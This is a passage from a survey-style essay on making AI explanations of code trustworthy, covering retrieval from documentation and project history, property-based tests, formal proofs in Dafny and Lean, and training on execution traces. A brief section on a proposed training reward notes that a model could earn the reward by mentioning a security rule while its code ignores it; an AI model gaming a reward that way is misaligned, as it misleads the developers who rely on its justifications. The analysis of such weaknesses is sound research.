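Whether the model searches before or after writing the code also affects correctness. If a user wants to remove duplicates from a list and keep its order, `list(set(xs))` is wrong because it doesn't preserve order. A search for similar code will tend to find pages that recommend the same code, while a search based on the user's request is more likely to find a page on keeping the order.

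In the first design, the probability is P(c | x, d) × P(e | x, c, d), so the document can influence the code. But in any given case, the model might have written the same line without it. Removing the retrieved page from the input, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's erasure test, could provide evidence of whether the document influenced the code.

### What became of the proposal

The group does not appear to have published a working version of the explanation graph. Maninger now says the research aims to improve the quality and security of generated code through methods such as retrieval and constrained decoding, and does not mention explanations.

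Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, tested whether models can write code that calls web services. The models invented addresses and used wrong arguments, and no open-source model solved more than 40% of the tasks. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) uses the same benchmark to compare four settings: the prompt alone, retrieval, constrained decoding, and retrieval with constrained decoding. It counts an address as invented if the service's specification does not define it for the request type used.

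This is a form of grounding, since the specification is a source anyone can inspect. But the test applies to the code, not the explanation, so a model could call the right address and still misdescribe what the service does with the request.

### Answering questions from a project's history

Other researchers have built parts of what Maninger and colleagues imagined. Abedu, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Synergizing LLMs and Knowledge Graphs*, made a graph of a project's history instead of its code. The graph's nodes are users, commits (recorded changes to the code), issues and files. Its edges link a commit to, for example, its author, the issue it fixed and the files it changed.

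When a user asks how many people have contributed to the code, GPT-4o translates the question into a query in Cypher, a language for searching graphs. The database runs the query and returns a number, say 40, which GPT-4o puts into a sentence. A reader who knows Cypher can check the query to see exactly what the system counted.

Abedu and colleagues tested the system with 20 questions about each of five popular open-source projects, and it answered 65% correctly. Of 164 wrong responses they examined, 123 came from queries that misrepresented how the facts were related, while only ten used nodes or edges that did not exist. For example, when asked which commits on 8 June 2023 introduced bugs, the model searched by the date the bug was reported. Such a query runs without error and returns accurate records of real commits, but the answer is wrong because the query doesn't match the question.

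Telling the model to think step by step did not help. Two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 84% overall, and from 50% to 90% on questions that needed two or more relationships. On a larger set of 150 questions per project, the system scored 82%, compared with 70% for an older chatbot with fixed question types and 19% for GPT-4o with web search. GPT-4o's score suggests that access to sources isn't enough. It could search public web pages, but few of them state which developer fixed the most bugs in a given file, which has to be computed from the records.

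Twenty people also tried the system on five tasks each. They got 36% right with their usual tools and 84% with the chatbot, in about half the time. However, everyone did the tasks with their usual tools first and then repeated them with the chatbot, so familiarity may account for some of the gain.

### Who should build the graph

Questions about the code itself need a different graph, which either a parser or a language model can build. A parser works out the grammatical structure of code, called its syntax tree. Chinthareddy (2026), in *Reliable Graph-RAG for Codebases*, compared both methods with ordinary retrieval, which splits files into short pieces and finds those whose text is most similar to the question.

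Retrieval by similarity works poorly when the answer depends on connections between pieces of code. Suppose a developer asks which controllers, the parts of a web application that handle requests, use the shopping-cart logic. Similarity search finds the shopping-cart code but may miss the controllers that depend on it. With a graph of these connections, the system starts from the shopping-cart class and follows edges in both directions. If the class implements an interface, a list of operations that other code can rely on, the system also adds everything that uses that interface, including the controllers.

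Chinthareddy asked 15 questions about each of three Java projects and counted the fully correct answers.

| Project | Text similarity only | Graph built by a language model | Graph built by a parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopizer | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| ThingsBoard | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| OpenMRS Core | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Total of 45 | 31 | 38 | 43 |

The parser's graph did best overall, with twelve more correct answers than text similarity, but nine of those came from one project. The graph made no difference on ThingsBoard. The exact totals mean little because the samples are small and Chinthareddy was the only author.

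The problem with the language model's graph is easier to establish because it appears in the logs. On Shopizer, the model returned no record for 377 of the 1,210 files. Those files were missing from both the graph and the text search, so they couldn't be retrieved for any later question. Smaller batches or repeated attempts might have recovered some. The model took 200 seconds to build its graph, while the parser took under three. Indexing the project and answering all 15 questions cost $0.79 with the model's graph, $0.09 with the parser's and $0.04 without a graph.

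This suggests that the system Maninger and colleagues proposed should use a parser and other program analysis for everything that the code itself determines. The links they wanted to add are harder to produce, because no parser can determine which task a forum post is about. A classifier would have to judge that, and it could miss or mislabel posts, just as the language model missed files.

### Explanations from bug reports

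Pöttgen, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *From Issues to Insights*, came closest to testing retrieved explanations themselves. Their system explains the behavior of Mattermost, an open-source messaging platform, using only the project's GitHub issues. They included only closed issues, hoping that these describe finished features.

The system first rewrites the user's question in several ways, because the developers who wrote the issues may have used different words. It searches with each version, removes duplicates and keeps the 15 most relevant passages. A language model then writes the explanation, under instructions to use only these passages and to say so if they lack the answer. The system returns the explanation with the supporting evidence.

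Pöttgen and colleagues tested five small models on ten questions, with reference answers from the official documentation. The two best models scored 90% for agreement with the references and the weakest 68%. Scores for staying within the retrieved text ranged from 86% to 100%. The paper calls this "faithfulness", meaning faithfulness to the documents. The scores do not measure what caused the model's output.

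These scores deserve caution because they all came from Granite 3.1, a small language model that was also one of the five under test. To check the scoring, Pöttgen and colleagues shuffled the reference answers so that they no longer matched the questions. A reliable judge should then give scores near zero, but explanations from DeepSeek-R1, one of the two best models, still scored 23%.

A further test used ten questions unrelated to Mattermost, so the right response was to say that the issues contained no answer. Phi-4, the best model, scored 97% for staying within the sources. Zephyr scored only 20%, because it mostly answered from its training despite retrieval and an explicit instruction not to.

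### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

All these systems assume that the relevant knowledge is written down. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *PRAXIS* that it often isn't. A coding agent solved 19.1% of the tasks they gave it from specialised projects. When they also gave it the source code of everything the correct solution depended on, its success rate rose by only about a fifth.

In one task, the agent had to set up a search engine for documents. Its code ran without error but failed every test. Other code in the project wrapped each user's query in a fixed template before comparing it with the documents, so the documents needed the same template. This requirement was not documented in any comment or page. An explanation of the agent's code could have cited the documentation for every function and still been wrong to say that the search would work properly.

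PRAXIS creates the missing sources by having the agent practice on the project's own code. It deletes the bodies of existing functions and has the agent write them again, then runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and records any differences. The agent uses these differences to write short notes, each giving the conditions under which it applies, the rule, the supporting evidence, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. PRAXIS attaches each note to a function in a graph of the project's dependencies and shows it to the agent whenever the agent opens related code. The agent doesn't have to request the notes, which matters because it usually doesn't detect that it is missing something.

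With these notes, the agent solved 32.1% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the best rival system. When Jiang and colleagues had the agent take its notes from reading the code instead of practising, it solved only 27.5%. They measured only whether the code passed its tests, so the benefit for explanations is a guess, though the evidence field does provide what a grounded explanation needs.

Two engineers rated 75 of the notes on a five-point scale. The notes averaged 4.28 for accuracy but only 3.62 for how well a reader could trace the evidence, so a note can be correct even if a reader can't confirm it.

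The way PRAXIS combines notes is also open to question. If several notes state the same rule, it merges them and calculates the new confidence as

1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…,

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the separate scores. Two notes with a confidence of 0.5 each would fall below the system's threshold of 0.7, but together they get 0.75 and pass. This is the right formula if the notes are independent, meaning that one being wrong makes the other no more likely to be wrong. The same model wrote both, though, and it may have made the same mistake twice. Overall, the scores did track the engineers' ratings fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75.

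### Sources that mislead

The main objection to this view is that a source can be irrelevant, outdated or wrong, and the model may not detect this. Even accurate pages can do harm if they are irrelevant. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* reports that retrieved documentation helped a model use rarely seen functions but made it worse with common ones. The model could already use the common functions, and poor searches added pages that distracted it. The paper's remedy is to retrieve more selectively, for instance only when the model's confidence is low. Python's `set` is very common, so a model might explain it better without retrieval. But a model can have high confidence in a wrong answer, and a system that relies on confidence would then skip the search that would have corrected it.

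Outdated pages are harder to detect because their content was once correct. If the search returns a page for Python 3.5, the model may repeat the old warning about `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` even if the project uses a current version. A reader who follows the link will find that the page supports the warning, and will notice the error only by comparing the page's Python version with the project's.

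Retrieved documentation can also be too new for the project. If an old project still runs on Python 3.5 and the search returns the newest page, the model may wrongly state that the order is guaranteed. Always choosing the latest documentation therefore doesn't solve the problem. The system needs both the version from which the guarantee holds and the version that the project uses. A knowledge graph could store and compare them, provided that someone keeps them up to date.

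A project's own comments may be the most tempting source because they are beside the code. In *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts*, Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain (2026) tested what models do when comments and code conflict. They took 456 Java methods from 25 real systems, each with its documentation comment, its signature (the name, inputs and output type) and the beginning of a test. They planted errors in the comment, the code or both. Seven models looked for conflicts and ranked the parts by reliability, without being told what had changed. This method, called TRACE, produced 22,339 valid responses.

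The models detected between 67% and 94% of the faulty comments. Some also raised many false alarms on the unchanged methods, so Ulfat and colleagues subtracted each model's false-alarm rate. The adjusted detection rates were 55 to 77 percentage points for faulty comments, but only 14 to 43 points for faulty code. Detecting a conflict also didn't establish whether to trust the code or the comment. No model reliably ranked faulty code as less trustworthy, and for six of the seven, stated confidence was about the same whether they had detected a conflict or missed it.

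Part of the gap may reflect how visible the errors were. A false comment states the wrong behaviour, while a reader has to work out what a changed line of code does. The researchers planted equal numbers of obvious, ordinary and subtle errors in comments and code, but even the obvious errors may have been harder to notice in code. Real comments also go out of date in messier ways than the planted errors.

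The conflicts between comments and code that models most often fail to detect are those where the comment describes what the function should do and the code fails to do it. For example, a function's comment might read "returns the items in their original order" while its body is `return list(set(xs))`. A model that relies on the comment will wrongly explain that the function keeps the order, and can cite the comment as its source. Running the function on [3, 1, 2, 3] would expose the mistake.

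A good source helps only if it supports the sentence that cites it. The tests described here measure this indirectly. Pöttgen and colleagues had a small model judge whether a whole explanation stayed within the content of 15 passages, and the engineers who rated the PRAXIS notes judged the evidence for rules about code. A stricter test would check whether each sentence of an explanation is implied by the passage it cites. The documentation for sets supports "a set holds only unique elements" but not "so this line is right for your task", and a single link at the end of a paragraph can make both look equally well supported.

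### Matching the output to training text

A system can look for the documents a model learned from instead of giving it new ones. OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI presented in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training text is public. It takes a finished answer, finds stretches that appear word for word in the training data, and shows the user the documents that contain them.

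If a model writes `list(set(xs))` and the tool finds the same line in a tutorial, the match doesn't establish that the model got the line from there. A line this common would appear in many documents, and the model might have written it just as readily if any one of them had been missing. It might also have put the line together from what it had learned about `list` and `set` separately. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the matched documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. To show that a document mattered, researchers would have to retrain the model without it, or estimate the effect of doing so, and see whether the line became less likely.

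A match shows that the words were available to learn from, and it can reveal where a suspicious phrase has appeared before. But the search starts from a finished answer, as in the second design of Maninger and colleagues, and it matches identical wording whether or not it is true. An old forum post with the false claim that `list(set(xs))` keeps the order would match the model's false explanation perfectly.

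## The case for checking explanations against the program

Running `list(set(xs))` on [3, 1, 2, 3] shows that it does not always keep the order, even if someone wrote in an old forum post that it does. On the second view, the program is therefore a better authority than any source. A programming language gives each program a definite meaning, so a statement about the program can be checked the same way whether a model guessed it, copied it from a tutorial or worked it out correctly.

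A computer can't check an English sentence directly, though. Someone has to translate it into something a computer can run or prove, and much of the difficulty lies in that translation.

### A test for "this keeps the order"

For the claim about order, the translation can be a property-based test. In Hypothesis, a Python tool for such tests, it takes three lines, not counting imports:

```python
@given(lists(integers()))
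def test_keeps_order(xs):
    assert list(set(xs)) == sorted(set(xs), key=xs.index)
```

The first line tells Hypothesis to generate lists of whole numbers. The last line compares the output of the model's code with a list of the same distinct items, sorted by where each first appears in `xs`. When Hypothesis finds a list for which the two differ, it looks for a simpler one that also fails. Here the simplest is [1, 0], which comes back as [0, 1]. A one-item list can have only one order, and a two-item list that starts with 0 comes back unchanged because the set stores 0 in the first slot of its table.

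A reader can confirm this counterexample in seconds without knowing anything about hash tables or the model. But the test's value depends on the comparison in its last line. If that line compared only the lengths of the two lists, the test would pass on every input, and a careless reader might take that as support for the claim about order.

### Debugging by experiment

A language model can propose ways to check its own explanations. In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT follow a procedure that the computer scientist Andreas Zeller calls scientific debugging. Their system, AutoSD, gives the model a faulty function, a failing test and the error message. The model writes a hypothesis about the fault, a prediction that should come true if the hypothesis is right, and an experiment to test it.

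The experiment can be a small edit to the code followed by another run of the test, or a command for a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and shows the values of its variables. Ordinary software runs the experiment and returns the result. The model then decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. It can repeat the cycle up to three times before it writes a fix, and the record of these steps serves as the explanation. For a function that returns `list(set(xs))` and fails on [3, 1, 2, 3], the model might suspect the set, predict that the set will give 1 before 3, and have the debugger print its items.

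To test whether real results mattered, Kang and colleagues had the model invent the debugger's output. The share of runs that produced a fix passing the tests fell from 73% to 63%. The model's confidence also became misleading. With real results, fixes that followed its declaration that it had finished debugging were 12 percentage points more likely to pass than other fixes, but with invented results they were 11 points less likely. A record of invented experiments looks like a real one, so someone who reads only the text may not notice the difference.

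AutoSD did little to improve repairs. The same model repaired 187 of 200 planted bugs with AutoSD and 177 when simply asked for a fix. On two collections of real Java bugs, it repaired 76 and 113 with AutoSD, compared with 87 and 110 when simply asked.

Twenty people, six of them professional developers, also judged whether proposed fixes were correct. For five of six real bugs, participants with the explanation were right more often than those without it and took about as long. On one planted bug, accuracy fell because some participants accepted the model's reasoning without much scrutiny. Only one of the six professionals found the explanations satisfactory. Their suggestions included connecting the explanations to specifications or "business logic", which a debugger cannot supply.

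### Bug explanations that a computer can run

A debugger shows what happened in particular runs, but developers often want to know the general cause of a bug. When Microsoft's Copilot agent proposed a fix for a bug in .NET, a software platform, the lead developer asked, "what causes us to get into this situation in the first place?" *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) reports this exchange and presents a system that answers such questions with conditions a computer can check.

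An explanation from AutoCodeSherpa has three parts. The input condition I describes the inputs that trigger the bug. The infection condition F describes the faulty state inside the program at a particular line. The output condition O describes the visible failure. The definition uses Hoare triples, a standard notation in which {I} P {O} means that if program P starts with I true and finishes, O is true at the end. If C is the part of the program before the chosen line, the explanation must satisfy

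{I} P {O}, {I} C {F} and {not I} C {not F}.

The infection condition must therefore be true at that line for inputs that trigger the bug and false for all others. Suppose a function should keep the order of `xs` but returns `list(set(xs))`, and all the numbers in `xs` are between 0 and 7. The input condition is that the distinct numbers do not first appear in ascending order. The infection condition is that the set's items come out in a different order from `xs`. The output condition is that the returned list is in the wrong order.

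AutoCodeSherpa starts from a bug report in English. In one report, SymPy, a Python library for algebra, returned `f(g(2))` unevaluated instead of 16. A language model thinks of similar inputs and then writes a property-based test, which in this case checks that `f(g(x))` stays unevaluated for every whole number x in some range. The system runs the test on the faulty program. If some inputs don't fail, or fail for an unrelated reason, the model revises the conditions. A second agent then searches the code for functions that may contain the bug, and a third proposes infection conditions. In the SymPy case, the third agent found that the bug occurs when a function's argument is itself a function. The system rejects an infection condition that is false for an input that triggers the bug, or true in a test unrelated to the bug. These runs cover only a sample of inputs, so they test the Hoare triples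 without proving them.

Kang and colleagues tried this on 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The system produced a test for 433 reports. The input condition was correct in 85.7% of these tests, the output condition in 79.0%, and both in 73.4%. The system found infection conditions for 289 reports, and 79.7% of the conditions were correct. Much of this accuracy came from checking, since only 51.6% of the model's first attempts at a test were correct. Revision repaired 83 faulty tests and broke two correct ones, and the system discarded another 44 tests, 35 of them faulty.

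The explanation includes a test, so it can also screen patches. The researchers compared AutoCodeSherpa's tests with those from two coding agents, SpecRover and OpenHands, on 396 patches written by SpecRover.

| Source of the tests | Wrong patches rejected, of 245 | Correct patches rejected, of 151 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeSherpa | 105 | 19 |
| OpenHands | 47 | 15 |
| SpecRover | 29 | 4 |

AutoCodeSherpa rejected more than twice as many wrong patches as either agent, but it still accepted 140 wrong patches, compared with 132 correct ones. For 53 of the wrong patches it accepted, the test checked only whether an error had disappeared. For another 51, the bug report described the faulty behaviour but didn't fully describe what should happen instead. The remaining 36 did what was requested in the report, but the developers' fixes went further.

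A condition can also be accurate without identifying the cause of a bug. One report concerned `urlize` in Django, a framework for building websites. Django has two functions with that name, and one just calls the other. AutoCodeSherpa's conditions described the calling function, but the bug was in the one it calls. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations sometimes describe what occurs alongside a bug instead of what causes it.

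### Which evidence the model needs

Systems like these must choose what to show the model before it writes an explanation. One option is a program slice, which contains only the lines that could affect a particular value (a backward slice) or that the value could affect (a forward slice). If a long function contains `unique = set(xs)` and later `result = list(unique)`, a backward slice from `result` keeps these two lines and leaves out unrelated lines.

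Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, tested whether slices lead to better explanations of failed tests. They translated 12 Java bugs into Python and prepared eight kinds of evidence: the code, the failing test, the error message, the function's documentation comment and four kinds of slice. They gave three models 93 combinations of these and scored each explanation on six criteria, worth one point each. The criteria included identifying the problem, giving a clear causal chain and suggesting a concrete next step.

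The effect of slices depended on the model. Slices helped gpt-5-mini the most, though its scores stayed low. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained most from the code and the failing test. As part of a pair, the code raised its average score by about 1.2 points and the failing test by about 1.0. Adding the documentation comment lowered its score by about half a point, which fits Ulfat and colleagues' finding that comments can mislead a model. When slices were the only evidence, they mostly helped with a criterion that counts references to line numbers and function names. The researchers had printed line numbers beside the slices, so some of this gain may come from the model copying them.

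The models then tried to fix the bugs, with and without the explanations. This table shows the share of fixes that made the failing test pass when the explanations drew on three kinds of evidence.

| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scoring quarter of explanations | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 34% | 89% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 42% | 38% | 71% |
| gpt-5-mini | 31% | 35% | 58% |

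For two of the models, a poor explanation was associated with worse results than no explanation. This doesn't establish that the explanations caused the difference, because a bug that is hard to explain may also be hard to fix. There were only 12 bugs. Porbeck and colleagues also reran only the failing test, so some fixes may have broken something else.

### Checking a name by rebuilding the function

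An explanation can be as short as a function's name. In *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers*, Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024) worked with a program synthesizer, which searches for code that fits given examples of inputs and outputs. The code it produces is hard to read, with functions called `g1` and `g2`. Their system, NomNom, has a language model propose meaningful names and then tests them.

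NomNom first records what each function returns when the program runs on the examples. If `g2` turns [2, 7, 1] into 7 and [9, 2, 7, 1] into 9, the name `findLargestElement` seems likely. NomNom then gives only this name and the input and output types to a second language model, which writes a function to match. NomNom replaces `g2` with the new function and checks whether the whole program still fits the examples. If it does, the name contained enough information to write a working replacement.

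Judged against an expert's names for 144 programs, the names proposed by the model alone were right 24% of the time. Adding the recorded inputs and outputs raised this to 60%, and discarding names that failed the check raised it to 82%. But the check rejected so many names that the system answered only 42% of requests, down from 97%. Letting the model try again after a rejection raised the share of requests answered to 76%, with 79% of the names correct.

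In two small studies, each with 18 student programmers, 76% of responses approved of NomNom's names and 2% approved of names from the model alone. The studies' measure of how well participants understood the programs rose from 18% to 76%. The synthesizer's code is unusually obscure, so good names probably help more here than they would in ordinary code.

The check can miss errors that the examples don't expose. The second model's `findLargestElement` started from 0, so it would return 0 for a list of negative numbers, but it passed because no example contained negative numbers. `list(set(xs))` could get a false name in the same way. If someone called it `unique_in_order` and the only example was [1, 2, 3, 2], a second model would probably write a function that does keep the order. That function would fit the example, so NomNom would accept the name.

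### What a proof covers

A proof covers every input, but only the conditions in the formal specification. For the running example, the conditions on the output r could be:

- for every x, x is in r exactly when x is in `xs`
- for all positions i < j, r[i] ≠ r[j]
- for all positions i < j, first(r[i]) < first(r[j]),

where first(x) is the position at which x first appears in `xs`. The first two mean that r has the same elements as `xs` and no repeats. Both `list(set(xs))` and `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` meet them for every list, so a proof of these two can't support the claim that `list(set(xs))` keeps the order. Only the third condition separates the two lines, and `list(set(xs))` fails it on [1, 0]. If a system omits that condition but labels the code "verified", a reader may assume that the proof covers every sentence of the explanation.

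*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to catch such gaps. It takes a program, an English description and a set of formal conditions called annotations, and checks every pair in both directions. The program is in Dafny, a language with a built-in tool that tries to prove that code meets its annotations, and that proof is one of the six checks. In each of the others, GPT-4 rebuilds one part from another, and Clover compares the result with the original. It compares programs by running them on five inputs, and annotations by having Dafny prove them equivalent. GPT-4 judges whether the English descriptions mean the same thing.

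Suppose the description requires the order to be kept, but the annotations contain only the first two conditions. Dafny would accept the code. But when GPT-4 rebuilds the annotations from the description, it should include the condition about order. Dafny could not then prove the old and new annotations equivalent, so Clover would reject the set.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs and four faulty variants of each. They built the variants so that the code still met its annotations. Dafny alone would therefore have accepted all 240, but Clover rejected them all. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%) when each check had one try, and 52 (87%) with ten tries. It also rejected nine of 33 programs from another collection, and six of those programs turned out to be incorrect.

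The least reliable part of Clover was its comparison of English descriptions, because GPT-4 often overlooked information that appeared in only one of them. In 60 cases where the annotations were too weak, the check that rebuilt them from the description and compared them in Dafny caught all 60, even with ten tries. The check that turned the annotations into English and compared descriptions caught only 13. Clover also requires each description to determine exactly one output for every input, so the true statement that `list(set(xs))` may return its items in any order would fall outside its scope.

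### Verified code in 2025 and 2026

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is a later, larger test with 12,504 formal specifications. Models had to write both the code and the proof for a given specification, usually with five attempts per task. At least one of nine models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) warns against using existing benchmarks to compare languages, because the tasks differ so much between languages.

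Models have quickly improved at writing the proofs. On an older benchmark, in which the model adds whatever Dafny needs to verify existing code, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 a little over a year later. But Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of successful answers by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. The proofs were valid, but they did not prove what the task's designers intended.

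In those tests the model received the specification, but *VeriContest* (2026) also has models write it from an English description of a programming problem. GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested and older than the GPT-6 models, solved 97.5% of the problems when it only had to write code. It produced a correct specification for 57.2%, a proof for 13.8%, and all three together for only 6.8%. Proofs were the larger obstacle, but Dafny or Lean will reject a faulty proof, whereas a faulty specification can pass unnoticed.

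Agents do much better with whole projects when people write the specifications. For *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) converted 43 software projects to Lean and wrote or translated 2,705 specifications for them. One, for a small banking program, is that creating an account that does not already exist gives it a balance of zero. An explanation might include this kind of statement, and a computer can check the Lean version for every account and every ledger. The best agent wrote code and proofs that met every specification in 27 of the 43 projects. It could not prove any specifications in the hardest projects, often because a proof depended on several parts of the project.

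A high verification rate can also mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that has a model write Dafny code and translates it into Python, using Claude Opus 4.7 and a set of simple programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of those had any condition on their output, and just 1.9% referred to a function or condition in a separate specification. For most of the others, Dafny had proved basic properties, such as that the program stops, but nothing general about whether the answer was right.

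The 1.9% figure overstates the problem somewhat because, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, a program can have a meaningful condition without referring to a separate specification. They also built a system that always requires such a reference, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. In their example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list requires only that the answer be at least zero, so a program that always returns 0 meets it.

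A developer can detect a weak specification by testing it on answers known to be wrong, a method that Vempaty and colleagues take from *VeriContest*. In the running example, the developer could test the conditions about elements and repeats on the input [1, 0] and the wrong output [0, 1]. Both conditions accept this output, so the specification must be missing something. A valid proof for all lists does not reveal this gap.

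Correct output may not be enough either. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competitive programming problems. When the researchers translated the verified programs into Python and ran the original tests, only six passed, while 44 took too long and two used too much memory. The proofs covered the programs' answers but not their running time or memory use, so "this solves the problem" would have been a misleading explanation for 46 of the 52 programs.

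### A proposal to reward explanations that match the code

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that coding systems should supply a justification with every program, and that developers should train these systems by checking the justifications against the programs. They want justifications to have two properties. Cognitive alignment means a justification is in natural language and follows human reasoning closely enough for a non-expert to evaluate it without reading the code. Semantic faithfulness means it accurately reflects the system's internal process and a computer can verify it against the code.

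Semantic faithfulness requires an explanation to be both correct and faithful, but checking it against the code can establish only that it is correct. Training a system only on such checks would not specifically reward it for reporting the real cause.

The paper illustrates two training rewards with a server that takes profile pictures and, for security, should accept only files whose names end in .png. The model earns one of these rewards only if its justification discusses this rule, so that it learns to address what matters in the field. With this reward alone, a model could be rewarded for mentioning the rule even if its code accepts any file.

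The other design compares justifications for two versions of the code that behave alike. One version doesn't check the file name, and the other logs a warning but saves the file anyway. The model earns the reward if its justifications are consistent. This discourages it from calling code safe just because a check appears in it. But a model that wrongly called both versions safe would also earn the reward, as would one that wrongly claimed that both `list(set(xs))` and the equivalent `[*set(xs)]` keep the order.

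Xu and colleagues also propose a check for use after training. Existing techniques would estimate which parts of the code the model relied on for each part of its justification. The system would then write the model's reasoning as formal rules and compare them with the program's meaning. Suppose the model calls the server safe because it contains an `if` statement that tests file names. If analysis of the program finds a path on which the server saves a file that fails this test, the rule behind the justification is false. This check goes further than the rewards, but it requires an accurate account of what the model relied on, which is hard to get.

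The paper is a proposal without experiments, but results from other systems support parts of it. AutoCodeSherpa and NomNom show that rejecting explanations that fail a check makes the remaining ones more accurate, though neither used the checks to train a model.

### Limits of tests and proofs

An old objection to testing is that it covers only finitely many inputs. If a claim fails on one input in a hundred, 100 random tests have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing every failure. With 500 tests the chance falls below 1%, but some failures are much rarer than one in a hundred. Defenders of testing can reply that many false explanations fail on simple inputs, as "this keeps the order" does on [1, 0]. When a test finds no counterexample, the system can report which inputs it tried instead of calling the claim proved. Where a rare failure would be serious, a proof may be worth the extra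 work.

Proofs and tests both require someone to decide what the program should do, and users often leave this unstated. A request to "remove duplicates" doesn't settle whether order matters. The 51 incomplete bug reports behind AutoCodeSherpa's errors show how common such gaps are, even in projects with experienced developers. Writing a test or specification can expose these gaps. A system could then ask the user whether [1, 0] may come back as [0, 1], a question that someone who has never seen a formal specification can answer.

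Formal tools can find some mistakes in the specification itself. Vero lets agents prove that no program could meet a specification, or that the project's reference code breaks it. Ye and colleagues found several errors this way that human reviewers had missed. This works only when the specification conflicts with itself or with the code. A specification that omits the order is consistent, and `list(set(xs))` meets it, so neither kind of proof would reveal that the user wanted something else.

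Reasons for design choices are harder still to check. "I used a set because it is fast and easy to maintain" contains several claims. A developer can measure the speed, but whether the code is easy to maintain depends on who will maintain it and how the project will change. A system could mark such statements as unchecked, or leave them out for a developer who only wants to know whether the code works. The explanation also includes a claim about why the model chose a set, which no measurement of the program can test.

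## The case for training models on what programs do

Tests and proofs catch a false explanation after the model has written it. The third view is that training could prevent the error. On this view, a model writes that `list(set(xs))` keeps the order because it has learned what such code looks like and what people write beside it, but not what the code does. If training taught the model that [3, 1, 2, 3] comes out as [1, 2, 3], it could describe the line correctly without searching for documents or running a test.

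Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team argues in *CWM* (2025) that learning code as text is not enough to master coding, because a programmer also knows how each line changes the variables. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) points out that a line such as `x = foo(y)` in the training text teaches a model how such lines are written, but not what values `x` can take or which branches of `foo` run. Meta's team mainly wanted to improve the code that models write. Training on what programs do might also improve models' explanations, but only if they can put what they have learned into words.

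### How a run becomes training text

Suppose the running example is a short function:

```python
def dedupe(xs):
    unique = set(xs)
    result = list(unique)
    return result
```

Python can report the variables to a recording program as each line runs. For `dedupe([3, 1, 2, 3])`, the execution trace is:

| Variables before the line runs | Line |
|---|---|
| `xs` = [3, 1, 2, 3] | `unique = set(xs)` |
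| `xs` unchanged, `unique` = {1, 2, 3} | `result = list(unique)` |
| `xs` and `unique` unchanged, `result` = [1, 2, 3] | `return result`, which returns [1, 2, 3] |

Meta's format puts the source code first, then alternates between the variables and the next line, with an ellipsis for any value that has not changed. The result is ordinary text, so the model can learn it by predicting the next token. If c is the code, sₜ the variables before step t and aₜ the line that runs, training raises the probability

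P(s₁, a₁ | c) × P(s₂, a₂ | c, s₁, a₁) × P(s₃, a₃ | c, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂) × …

To predict the second row of the table, the model has to learn that `set` drops the repeated 3 and that 1 now comes before 3. *Debugging code world models* (2026) describes such a model as a world model, meaning that it predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

But a trace covers only one run. The trace for [1, 2, 3, 2] shows that the order is preserved. For a list of words, the order can change each time Python starts, and dataset builders try to avoid such variation. *CodeAlchemy* ran every program three times with the same random seeds and discarded about 75% of the files because their traces were empty or inconsistent. If the fixed seeds include the one for string hashes, a set of words appears to have a dependable order; otherwise, the filter may remove the program. Either way, the training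 data contains little evidence that Python does not guarantee the order.

### NExT and SemCoder

In *NExT*, Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-L to repair faulty Python functions and explain the faults, with an execution trace written as comments beside the code. Before any extra training, only about 30% of the sampled explanations described the error correctly, and some mentioned exceptions that did not appear in the trace.

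Ni and colleagues then had the model write 32 explanations, each with a fix, for every problem it usually failed. They kept the answers whose fix passed all the tests, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process for ten rounds. To evaluate the explanations separately from the fixes, they gave the explanations to smaller models and counted how many bugs those models could then fix. Human raters also scored explanations for 104 tasks, giving half marks to those that were partly correct but helpful.

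| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed at the first attempt | 23.2% | 49.3% |
| Bugs that smaller models fixed with the explanation | 22.5% | 28.8% |
| Human score for the explanations | 34.9% | 50.5% |

The explanations improved even though the filter checked only the fixes. But they still scored only about half the available marks and, judging by the smaller models' results, improved much less than the repairs did. A version that wrote fixes without explanations repaired about as many bugs at the first attempt, so a model can get better at repair without learning to explain.

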